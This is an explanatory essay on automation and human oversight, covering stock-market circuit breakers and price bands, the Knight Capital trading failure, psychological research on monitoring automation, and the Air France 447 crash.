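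Restoring a grid after a blackout is still largely manual. Operators start a few power stations without outside electricity, build small islands of supply around them, and reconnect customers in blocks small enough for each island to carry. Conditions differ every time, and the sensors and links that automation needs may have lost power. In Spain, several attempts to do this failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring regions. Telephone systems at local network companies and power stations also failed during the restoration. The panel recommended that grid operators and key power stations have voice links that work for at least 24 hours without public networks.

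## How automatic trading halts replaced judgement about when to stop

A stock exchange, unlike a pilot, can stop everything and start again later. But during a halt, investors who need cash can't sell and traders can't reduce risky positions. Until the late 1980s, US exchanges relied on people to decide when a halt was worth that harm. Fixed rules now halt trading whenever prices move too far, and exchange officials cannot overrule them.

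### Why floor officials lost control of the price

On the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), each stock had a specialist, a trader who stood at a post on the floor and matched brokers' orders. The specialist also had a duty to keep the market orderly, which meant buying with their firm's money when sellers outnumbered buyers, so that the price fell in small steps. If the imbalance was too large, the specialist could ask a floor official to approve a halt, then look for buyers and reopen trading at a price they would accept.

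The specialist often knew things that no price feed contained, such as which broker still had a large order to sell. But the arrangement worked only if most orders came to one place, and came slowly enough for a person to consider them. In a January 2010 review, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, reported that NYSE's share of trading in its own listed companies had fallen from 79 per cent in January 2005 to 25 per cent in October 2009. Over the same period, the average time NYSE took to fill a small order fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7 seconds.

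Algorithms now placed and cancelled most orders, on many exchanges at once. Thousands more trades could happen while an official worked out whether an absurd price came from news, a typing error or a faulty program. If NYSE slowed trading on its floor, orders could go to other exchanges.

### How the 1987 crash led to market-wide halts

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 per cent (IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1*). Some of the selling came from funds using portfolio insurance, which required them to sell index futures by formula as prices fell. Their sales pushed prices lower, which required more sales. Specialists ran short of money, and trading in some stocks stopped because there were no buyers.

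A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady concluded that exchanges should plan trading halts in advance rather than face "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure" (quoted in *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group*, a 2021 study by US exchanges and trading firms). The SEC approved the first market-wide halts in 1988 and has revised the thresholds three times since.

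| Approved | Index | Fall that triggers a halt | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow Jones | 250 or 400 points (then 12 or 19 per cent) | One or two hours |
| 1997 | Dow Jones | 350 or 550 points (then about 5.4 or 8.5 per cent) | 30 minutes or one hour |
| 1998 | Dow Jones | 10, 20 or 30 per cent | 30 minutes to the rest of the day |
| 2012 | S&P 500 | 7, 13 or 20 per cent | 15 minutes, 15 minutes or the rest of the day |

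The original rules set their thresholds in points, so they grew more sensitive as share prices rose. By July 1996, the 250-point threshold was a fall of only 4.5 per cent, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022). Raising the thresholds in early 1997 did not help for long. On 27 October that year, the Dow had fallen 350 points by 14:36, and trading stopped for half an hour. Within 24 minutes of trading resuming, the index was down 550 points, and the exchanges closed for the day.

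SEC staff later judged that neither halt had been necessary. The Dow had fallen only 4.54 per cent when the first halt began, a drop it had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945, and there was little sign that buyers had run out. The staff also thought the halts might have added to the selling, because the two thresholds were close together and traders knew that the second could end the day's trading. The SEC then approved much higher thresholds, set as percentages.

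### What a five-second pause did on 6 May 2010

The 1998 rules did not halt trading in the crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow fell about 9 per cent that afternoon, short of the 10 per cent threshold, and rebounded within minutes. A slightly larger fall would not have stopped trading either, because the worst of the fall came between 14:32 and 14:45, and the rules allowed no halt at 10 per cent after 14:30.

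The market was already falling when a fund manager started an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the algorithm was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In effect, it used volume to measure how much selling the market could absorb.

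That measure failed because high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were reselling the same contracts to one another. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the official report by the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC. An extra 27,000 contracts of volume would lead the algorithm to sell about 2,400 more, so it sold faster even as genuine buyers became scarcer.

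At 14:45:28, the computers of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, which is a long time for trading algorithms but hardly enough for a person to understand what is happening. A function called Stop Logic triggered the pause. It checks whether filling a chain of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, would push the price beyond a set range. If so, it suspends trades but lets traders keep entering and cancelling orders.

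Prices stabilised after the pause, and the E-mini began to recover. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the large seller's algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by 14:45 and kept selling until 14:51. The recovery began while the algorithm was still selling, which makes it more likely that the pause helped, but low prices might have attracted buyers anyway. An official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might be too short after major news (FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*).

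Individual stocks had no such coordinated pause, and some kept collapsing after the futures had started to recover. NYSE had its own slow-trading rule, but other exchanges did not follow it. Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* reports that Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said these differing rules had made the disruption worse. About 14 per cent of securities fell at least 10 per cent below their price at 14:40, and some traded at one cent. These one-cent prices were often stub quotes, placeholders that market makers posted to meet a duty to quote and never expected anyone to accept.

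That left exchange officials to sort out the trades afterwards. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, that had been made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of moments earlier. They chose the 60 per cent limit only after the event. Someone who had bought during the panic and quickly sold again could find the purchase cancelled and the sale still valid. That risk gives traders a reason to stay away when the market most needs buyers.

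### From pausing a stock to limiting its price

In June 2010, the SEC approved automatic pauses for individual stocks. If a stock's price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, all US exchanges had to stop trading it for five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). This fixed the weakness in NYSE's slow-trading rule, because orders could no longer go to another exchange.

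However, a bad trade had to happen before the pause could begin. The rule first paused trading that same month, after mistaken trades briefly doubled the Washington Post Company's share price. Nothing about the company had changed, and exchanges still had to cancel the trades.

In May 2012, the SEC approved a replacement, the Limit Up–Limit Down (LULD) plan. It sets a price band around each stock's recent price, and exchanges have to prevent trades outside that band. An order mistakenly priced far outside the band cannot trade at that price, so most such errors don't need a halt.

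### Following one stock through today's rules

The main thresholds have not changed since. The SEC made the market-wide halts permanent in 2022, and one exchange's March 2026 filing (Federal Register, 2026) keeps them unchanged. The price-band plan had no substantive amendments in 2025, according to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). An amendment in May 2026 only recorded an exchange's new name (SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of the Twenty-Sixth Amendment* (2026)), but another, approved in August, added bands for overnight trading.

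For the market-wide halts, a central data processor calculates the day's three thresholds from the previous close of the S&P 500. If the index closed at 5,000, they are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. From 9:30, the processor checks the index every second. If the index falls to 4,650, the exchanges stop trading all stocks for 15 minutes and then hold auctions to reopen them. A fall to 4,350 stops trading for another 15 minutes. Each of these halts can occur only once a day, and not from 15:25 onwards, so that the market can close normally. A fall to 4,000 at any time ends trading for the day.

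The bands for individual stocks move during the day. The processor starts with a reference price, the average price of eligible trades over the last five minutes. To avoid constant small changes, it updates this figure only when the new average differs by at least 1 per cent, and each reference price lasts at least 30 seconds. For a large company's stock above $3, the band is normally

reference price ± 5 per cent

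Suppose the reference price is $25 and the band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. At 14:10:00, bad news arrives and sellers use up every offer to buy above $23.75. The lowest offer to sell is now $23.75, the bottom of the band, and nobody takes it. This starts a limit state, in which people can still trade at $23.75 or higher, but not below.

Normal trading continues if buyers take all the shares on offer at $23.75, or sellers withdraw them, within 15 seconds. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause on every exchange at 14:10:15. Traders can send in orders during the pause, and an auction then sets the price at the level where the most shares can trade. If that price is $23.20, it becomes the new reference price, with a band from $22.04 to $24.36.

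Smaller companies have a 10 per cent band, and cheap stocks have wider ones. The band for large companies doubles in the last 25 minutes of the trading day. People at the listing exchange still decide whether to declare a pause when buyers' best price falls below the band but sellers' best price remains inside it.

Because the reference price moves, the bands limit how fast a stock can fall but not how far. If a price falls steadily and trades are spread evenly over time, the five-minute average is above the current price by about two and a half minutes of decline. The price therefore has to fall by about 2 per cent a minute to reach a 5 per cent band, or somewhat less if the reference price is due for an update. A stock that loses 0.5 per cent every minute could fall 26 per cent in an hour without a pause. This is reasonable, because investors have time to react to a slow decline. The market-wide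 thresholds instead respond to the total fall since the previous close, however long it took.

In 2025, stocks entered limit states 97,195 times. Only 11 per cent of these led to a pause, and the rest ended within 15 seconds. This suggests that many sharp moves come from a brief shortage of orders, although the figures can't show how many would have reversed without a price band. The 10,763 pauses averaged about 43 a day, and the roughly 1,000 largest companies together accounted for fewer than one a day.

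### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

Market rules respond to prices, but on 1 August 2012 the danger was in the orders of one firm, Knight Capital, which was among the largest traders of US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm describes what went wrong.

NYSE was launching a new programme for small investors that morning, and Knight's engineers had written router code for it. They reused a flag, a marker inside each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it in the router. Power Peg sent out small orders until they had filled the customer's order. In 2005, engineers moved the code that counted the filled shares to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. Without the count, Power Peg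 would keep sending orders after the customer's order had been filled.

In late July, a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check, and nobody did. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg.

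Warnings had begun at about 8:01, when an internal system sent staff the first of 97 emails that referred to the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Unlike the alarms in Ohio, which failed silently in 2003, these messages reached staff, but staff had no instruction to act on them.

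The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second. Staff struggled to find the cause while the system was running. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so the flag switched on Power Peg there too. After about 45 minutes, Knight held $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million. Investors rescued the firm within days, and a competitor merged with it the following year.

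A market-wide halt could not have helped, because Knight was buying some stocks and selling others in similar amounts, which hardly moved the index. Single-stock pauses at the time did not start until 9:45. Today's price bands apply from the opening and would probably have paused some of the stocks, since 37 of them moved more than 10 per cent. But Knight could still have lost money steadily in the others without their prices reaching a band.

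Knight, the broker, was best placed to stop the orders. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, already required brokers to have automatic controls that block orders before they reach an exchange if they exceed set financial limits or appear to be mistakes. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. If the positions built up evenly, they passed that limit in the first second. Knight also had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. It paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule.

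### Nearly 1,300 pauses in one morning

The price bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when US stocks opened sharply lower after a steep fall in Chinese shares. Trading paused 1,278 times in 471 securities that day, according to an SEC research note. The number of pauses was about 30 times the daily average in 2025. Of the 471 securities, 327 were exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single stock.

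A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning, many of the underlying stocks had not opened or were paused, so traders could not tell what the funds were worth or hedge their purchases. Many traders stayed away, and some funds fell much further than their holdings. Some funds then paused several times, because a reopening auction with few orders could produce another bad price, and the processor set the next band around that price. The bands also paused funds that were rising back towards their proper value.

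Each pause followed the rules, but together the pauses made the market harder to price. The rules treated each stock separately, although the prices of a fund and its holdings depend on one another. Protective relays in Spain caused a similar problem, as each protected its own plant but raised the voltage for neighbouring plants.

The day also exposed a weakness in how the market-wide fall was measured. The S&P 500 never fell much more than 5 per cent, while the largest fund tracking it fell 7.8 per cent. The index used prices from each stock's listing exchange, and many stocks had not yet opened there. The company that calculates the index later switched to prices from all exchanges, which NYSE thinks probably made the index more accurate before the halts of 2020.

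Exchanges also changed how they reopen a paused stock. An exchange can set limits on the auction price and, if the orders don't balance within them, extend the pause and widen the limits. In March 2020, some exchanges used this method, but Nasdaq did not. The MWCB Working Group found that funds reopening without it were more likely to pause again soon. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because different exchanges list different funds. Nasdaq has since adopted the method.

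### Whether a coming halt makes people sell faster

A halt might also cause the fall that it is meant to stop. Suppose an investor wants to sell today and sees the index approaching a threshold. Waiting might bring a better price, but it might also leave the investor unable to sell at all. Selling now makes sense if

p × L > c

where p is the chance of a halt before the investor sells, L the cost of being unable to sell during it, and c the cost of selling in a hurry. As the index nears the threshold, p rises and more people sell, which pushes the index closer still. Economists call this the magnet effect. The formula suggests that it should be strongest when a halt lasts a long time, because L is larger.

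On 1 January 2016, China introduced trading halts based on the CSI 300, an index of large companies. A 5 per cent move would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move would stop it for the rest of the day. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5 per cent shortly after lunch. When trading resumed, the loss reached 7 per cent in about six minutes. On Thursday, the index fell 5 per cent within 15 minutes of the opening, and after the halt the loss reached 7 per cent in about two minutes. Regulators suspended the rules that night, after four trading days, and blamed a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt can stop them.

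The speed of the second fall fits the theory well. So does the design, since the thresholds were only two percentage points apart and the higher one shut the market until the next day. The US halts of 1997 had much the same faults. But Chinese investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, and two bad days are too few to separate these causes.

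Studies with more data give mixed results. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) found that prices in Taiwan, where a stock could move only 7 per cent a day, accelerated towards the upper limit. It found only weak evidence of this at the lower limit, where fear of being trapped should matter most. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which optimistic investors borrow to buy more shares. They can't cut their holdings during a halt, so they have to do it beforehand. This makes prices lower and more volatile near the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. The model's halt lasts for the rest of the day, so its results apply better to China's 7 per cent rule than to a 15-minute halt.

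In response to the Chinese experience, an SEC advisory subcommittee recommended in 2016 that the first US threshold be raised from 7 per cent back to 10 per cent. The SEC kept it at 7 per cent, and no fall was large enough to trigger it until 2020.

### The four halts of March 2020

As the Covid-19 pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell 7 per cent below its previous close on four days within a ten-day period. The table uses figures from the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group.

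| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The mechanism worked, and exchanges promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities. Every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The slowest step was done by hand at CME, which did not receive the automatic halt messages for stocks. Its staff listened to a conference call and then stopped the related futures themselves, which took about a minute each time. About 4,400 contracts traded during these delays over the four days. Some options exchanges were also slow, and cancelled about 5,000 trades.

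The working group concluded that the thresholds had no magnet effect, meaning they had not drawn the index towards them. On 11 March the index fell 6.07 per cent and turned back before reaching 7, and on 16 March it turned back before reaching 13. After each halt, it fell past 7 per cent and settled at no particular level. This is evidence against a strong magnet effect, but the test is weak. The theory predicts that selling speeds up as the index nears a threshold, and on three of the four days the index crossed 7 per cent within six minutes of the opening (in one second on 16 March), which left little time to observe any change in pace. The only long approach during normal trading was on 18 March, and the working group describes that fall as gradual.

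It is also uncertain whether the halts calmed the market. The exchanges pointed out that prices became steadier afterwards. The SEC replied that US share prices are usually most volatile just after the opening, so they would have become steadier anyway. For the three early halts, there was almost no earlier trading to compare. The SEC found the evidence on volatility inconclusive, but saw no sign that the halts had harmed the market. *Circuit breakers and market quality* (2022) is more positive, but it is a study by the World Federation of Exchanges, the trade body of the exchanges that run the halts.

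Pauses in single stocks are common enough to allow better comparisons. Hautsch and Horvath, in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), used detailed Nasdaq order data to compare paused stocks with similar ones that kept trading. They found that pauses interrupted price trends and helped traders find a new price, but that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices both rose afterwards. This is the best evidence of the three. It suggests that halts give people time to work out what a stock is worth, but there is little sign that they calm traders, as their defenders usually claim.

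The SEC made the market-wide rules permanent with conditions. The exchanges must study any halt and report on it within six months, and review the rules after any fall of more than 5 per cent. Large trading firms must take part in a test each year and confirm that they can process the halt messages, or have tried to. NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026) announced one such test for a Saturday in April. When the SEC approved the rules, a single failure could still have disrupted the index, because the three data centres that calculated it separately all belonged to one company. The company said it would arrange an independent calculation.

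### Why overnight trading leaves the halt to people

Several US exchanges planned to start trading overnight on 6 December 2026, from 21:00 to 4:00. In the second quarter of 2026, overnight trading on existing private venues made up 0.8 per cent of total trading, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). With so few orders, one large sale can move a price a long way without any news.

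The new rules therefore use wider bands that stay fixed all night. The limits are normally based on the closing price and the last substantial trade as of 19:45, with the lower limit 20 per cent below the lower of the two and the upper limit 20 per cent above the higher. If our stock closed at $25 and its last substantial trade by 19:45 was at $24, its overnight band would run from $19.20 to $30.

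Trades outside the band remain impossible, but a price that reaches its edge does not trigger an automatic pause. Staff at the listing exchange decide whether to halt the stock, for example because orders keep arriving outside the band. If they do, trading in it stays halted until the overnight session ends, as the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) explains. A halt that long disrupts trading more than a five-minute pause, and the slower pace of overnight trading gives staff more time to consider it. The exchanges describe the arrangement as temporary and plan to propose permanent rules once they have data from overnight trading.

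## How well people watch automation and take over from it

Designers count on pilots and power station operators to notice when an automatic controller fails and to take over from it. The staff who decide on overnight trading halts do much the same job, and may watch their screens for weeks before they need to stop anything. Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied how well people can do this job.

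### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a job can make the part left to people harder. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. They also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

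Watching automation is difficult because so little happens. Bainbridge cited experiments in which people could not pay effective attention to a quiet display for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, which nobody did in Ohio in 2003. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer uses more information and decides faster than a person can, the operator cannot check each decision as the computer makes it and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. However, the designer may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

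Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An operator who has only watched for months may overcorrect and set the process swinging, then be unable to tell whether the original fault or the correction caused the swings. The operator also needs to know the current state of the process and how it is likely to behave. In manually controlled plants, operators often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this. An operator answering a sudden alarm doesn't have that time, and needs more skill than usual because the process is probably already behaving strangely.

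Bainbridge also warned that later generations of operators would lack the experience of those in early automated plants, who had once run them by hand. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice.

Bainbridge reached these conclusions by reasoning from other people's studies. Each step of that reasoning can be tested separately, and some steps have held up better than others.

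### What happens to attention after half an hour

In the Second World War, airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. They missed more blips the longer they watched, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, according to *Workload Transition*, a book on crews whose workload changes suddenly.

Mackworth built a blank clock face with a single hand that moved one step every second. Twelve times in each half hour it moved two steps at once, and the person watching had to press a key. People missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half hour and 26 to 28 per cent in each half hour after that. A half-hour break restored their performance, and so did a telephone call urging them to try harder.

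These results support Bainbridge, although *Ironies of Automation* goes too far in calling sustained monitoring "impossible". After two hours, people were still catching nearly three-quarters of the signals. But a quarter is a lot to miss if a single fault can destroy an aircraft, and Mackworth's watchers had a signal every two and a half minutes on average, while real faults may be years apart.

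### Why people stop checking a reliable machine

Most operators also have other things to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied this in two experiments with 40 people. Each participant flew a simple computer simulation for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch.

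For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant routine were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed. Some of them had a consistently poor routine, which suggests that automation with steady performance can make people less watchful even if it is not very good.

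When watching was their only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, regardless of how the routine behaved. This is an important qualification to Bainbridge's argument. The participants could keep watch, at least over half an hour, but when they were busy they directed their attention elsewhere.

Checking automation less often can be a sensible choice. Suppose a gauge takes five seconds to check, an operator checks it every minute, and the automation misses a fault once in 1,000 hours. The operator will make 60,000 checks, which take about 83 hours, for each fault found. Checking less often frees time for work that visibly needs doing, and it does harm only when the automation misses a fault.

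Experience does not seem to prevent complacency about automation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reports that experts become complacent as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also covers automation bias, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias. It affected teams as well as individuals, so adding a second watcher may help less than people hope.

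### Which flying skills fade

Evidence from pilots suggests that other skills suffer more from lack of use than the fine control of "gain and timing", at least among those who first learned to fly by hand. Bainbridge had expected fine control to suffer most.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They had flown an average of 17,844 hours each. Only two said that they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (A flight director is a display that shows the pilot which way to steer.)

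The pilots could still handle the aircraft. While arriving at an airport on basic instruments alone, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude on 5 of 48 occasions, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they made speed errors on 12 of 32 occasions while following the flight director and 2 of 32 without it.

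The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. The researchers took away the computer that normally manages the route and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons. Nearly all could still tune and follow a beacon, but only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Four read out an altitude from the chart and then failed to descend to it.

The researchers also switched off the warnings that identify faulty instruments and introduced three faults. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but five did not check another altimeter, and 12 left their assigned altitude. In the last test, the researchers made every airspeed display in the cockpit wrong, and 15 of the 16 pilots flew close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning. Fourteen lowered the nose in response, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning at least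 four times, and one did so 13 times.

Roughly every two minutes during normal flying, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time on autopilot and 7 per cent of the time when flying by hand on basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Because there were only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be between about 0.1 and 0.8. The correlation also does not show that inattention eroded the pilots' skills. Casner and colleagues had no comparison group from less automated aircraft, so they could not tell how much of the weakness was due to automation.

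Still, the pattern matches a 1971 experiment in which pilots who had not flown for four months kept their hand skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and recognise abnormal situations. Casner and colleagues caution that their result may not hold for pilots who flew less by hand in early training, a worry Bainbridge had about later generations.

### Whether more automation makes takeover worse

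In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. When the system failed, people who had relied on it and lost track of the situation were slower to make decisions. People who had kept more control over the decisions were less affected.

Later experiments varied how much the machine did. The main result of a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 such experiments was that more automation went with better performance while the automation worked, and with worse performance when it broke down. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom helped write the meta-analysis, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They defend the meta-analysis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

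The meta-analysis measured this with a rank correlation, in which +1 means more automation always went with better results and −1 means it always went with worse results. The average was +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 after a breakdown. Only nine experiments measured performance after a breakdown. More automation made performance worse in five, made almost no difference in three, and helped in one.

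The harm looked greatest when a machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. Across six experiments that included this change, the figure after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of them measured takeover after a breakdown, and both came from one research group in Berlin. The hypothesis is plausible but has little evidence so far. Most participants in the 18 experiments were also students, whose skills and habits differ from those of professionals.

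*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested crews of expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews worked through test procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation did no worse, and by one measure they understood the plant better.

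Wickens and colleagues replied that the valve had failed but the automation had kept working, so the crews never had to take over from it. This is a fair objection, since an aid that works during an emergency ought to be useful. They also noted that there were only eight crews in each condition, and that the operators reported feeling further removed from the process with more automation. These criticisms weaken the contrary evidence, but they don't replace the missing tests with professionals. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for real workplaces.

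Earlier findings on cars are also mixed, according to Vasta and Biondi's *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (2025). Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the car was partly driving itself, but others found that their mental workload was similar to ordinary driving.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were at the controls. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked the aircraft's pitot probes, the tubes that measure speed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The speed readings became inconsistent, so the computers disconnected the autopilot and switched to alternate law, a flight control mode with no firm protection against stalling.

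The table follows BEA's final report.

| Minutes and seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The pilot flying takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 0:11 | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds, and mentions alternate law |
| 0:31 | The left speed display is correct again |
| 0:44 | The nose is back near 6 degrees and the roll is under control |
| 0:46 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously, and the pilot applies full thrust and raises the nose |
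| About 1:01 | All three displayed speeds agree |
| 1:37 | The captain returns |
| 1:40 | The stall warning stops, with the aircraft still stalled |
| About 2:12 | The pilot lowers the nose, and the warning soon starts again |
| 4:12 | The first ground proximity warning sounds |
| 4:23 | The recording ends |

Everyone on board died. AeroSafety World (2012) put the whole sequence at four and a half minutes.

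The stall warning could have misled the crew. It depended on the angle of attack, and the computers treated that measurement as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. As the aircraft fell at about 10,000 feet per minute, its angle of attack passed 40 degrees, the measured speeds dropped and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the measurements became valid and the warning started again. A pilot who relied on the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

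The captain came back in the middle of this, less than three minutes before the crash. He did not have the mental picture that Bainbridge's plant operators took 15 to 30 minutes to build. The copilots had been in their seats throughout, but during cruise they had been watching the autopilot fly.

### The parts played by skill, displays and training

BEA's stated causes of the Air France 447 crash included "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path", as quoted in AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). The pilot moved the side-stick almost from stop to stop while trying to level the wings, and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. At first, this looks like a loss of hand-flying skill. Bainbridge had predicted this sort of overcorrection.

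The copilot had had little opportunity to practise flying by hand. In the previous six months, the copilot had flown 368 hours, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If each take-off and landing involved five minutes of manual flying, the total was less than three hours, or under 1 per cent of the time flown. Almost none of that would have been at cruising altitude, where the thin air makes an aircraft respond differently.

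But 44 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the roll was under control, the angle of attack was below 5 degrees, and the aircraft was flyable. Poor stick handling cannot account for the nearly four minutes that followed, when the main problem was that the pilots did not recognise the stall.

The design of the displays explains more. The A330 gave its pilots no direct reading of the angle of attack, the one number that would have shown the stall plainly. The two side-sticks also move independently, so neither copilot could feel what the other was doing. At one point the second copilot silently took control, and the first silently took it back almost at once. But the stall warning reversed only late, after it had sounded for 54 seconds without a break, and it was correct for most of that time. A better-designed warning might have helped the crew recover, but it would not have prevented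 the stall.

Training is the most likely explanation for that first minute. All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable speed readings in a simulator during the 2008–09 training season, but BEA found that the copilots had not practised this, or flying by hand, at high altitude. Pilots at the time commonly learned to respond to a stall warning near the ground by adding full thrust and losing as little height as possible. At 37,000 feet, there is little extra thrust and plenty of height to lose.

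In an experiment by Casner and colleagues, 15 of 16 experienced pilots also came close to stalling a simulated 747 when their airspeed displays were wrong, so it is hard to blame the accident on two unusually weak pilots. Nearly all the pilots in the experiment did lower the nose when the stall warning came, but they were expecting tests, and a 747 warns of a stall by shaking the control column, which is harder to ignore than a sound.

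### Whether more practice helps

Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, where manual control is out of the question, practice in a simulator. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, night-shift operators switched the process to manual when no managers were there to stop them, possibly to keep up their skills.

The pilots' results suggest that flying by hand needs only occasional practice, but that navigating and diagnosing faults need more. Yet pilots who said they had at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better in any of the three fault tests than those who had not. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots learn to recognise the few familiar failures covered in such practice and are not prepared for others.

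Bainbridge had already pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies, such as comparing instruments and working out which can be trusted. Written procedures can't cover every case either, and she thought it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their judgment. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to handle full stalls and unreliable airspeed. This training addresses the gap that Air France 447 exposed, but such accidents are so rare that its effect will be hard to measure.

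### Clearer displays

An automatic controller can hide a developing fault by correcting for it. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic controllers to report their own unusual movements, and to fail obviously instead of gradually. On the China Airlines 747 that dived over the Pacific in 1985, the autopilot compensated for an engine problem until it could no longer hold the wings level, and the crew did not notice how much correction it was applying.

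Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, says displays should show what state the automation is in, what it will do next, and when the conditions for that next step are missing. His example is Korean Air Lines flight 007, which a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983 after it strayed off course. The crew probably did not realise that the autopilot was still holding a compass heading and had not switched to following the planned route. A display that accurately showed only the current mode would have been easy to overlook, whereas an alert that the expected change had not happened would have been much harder to miss.

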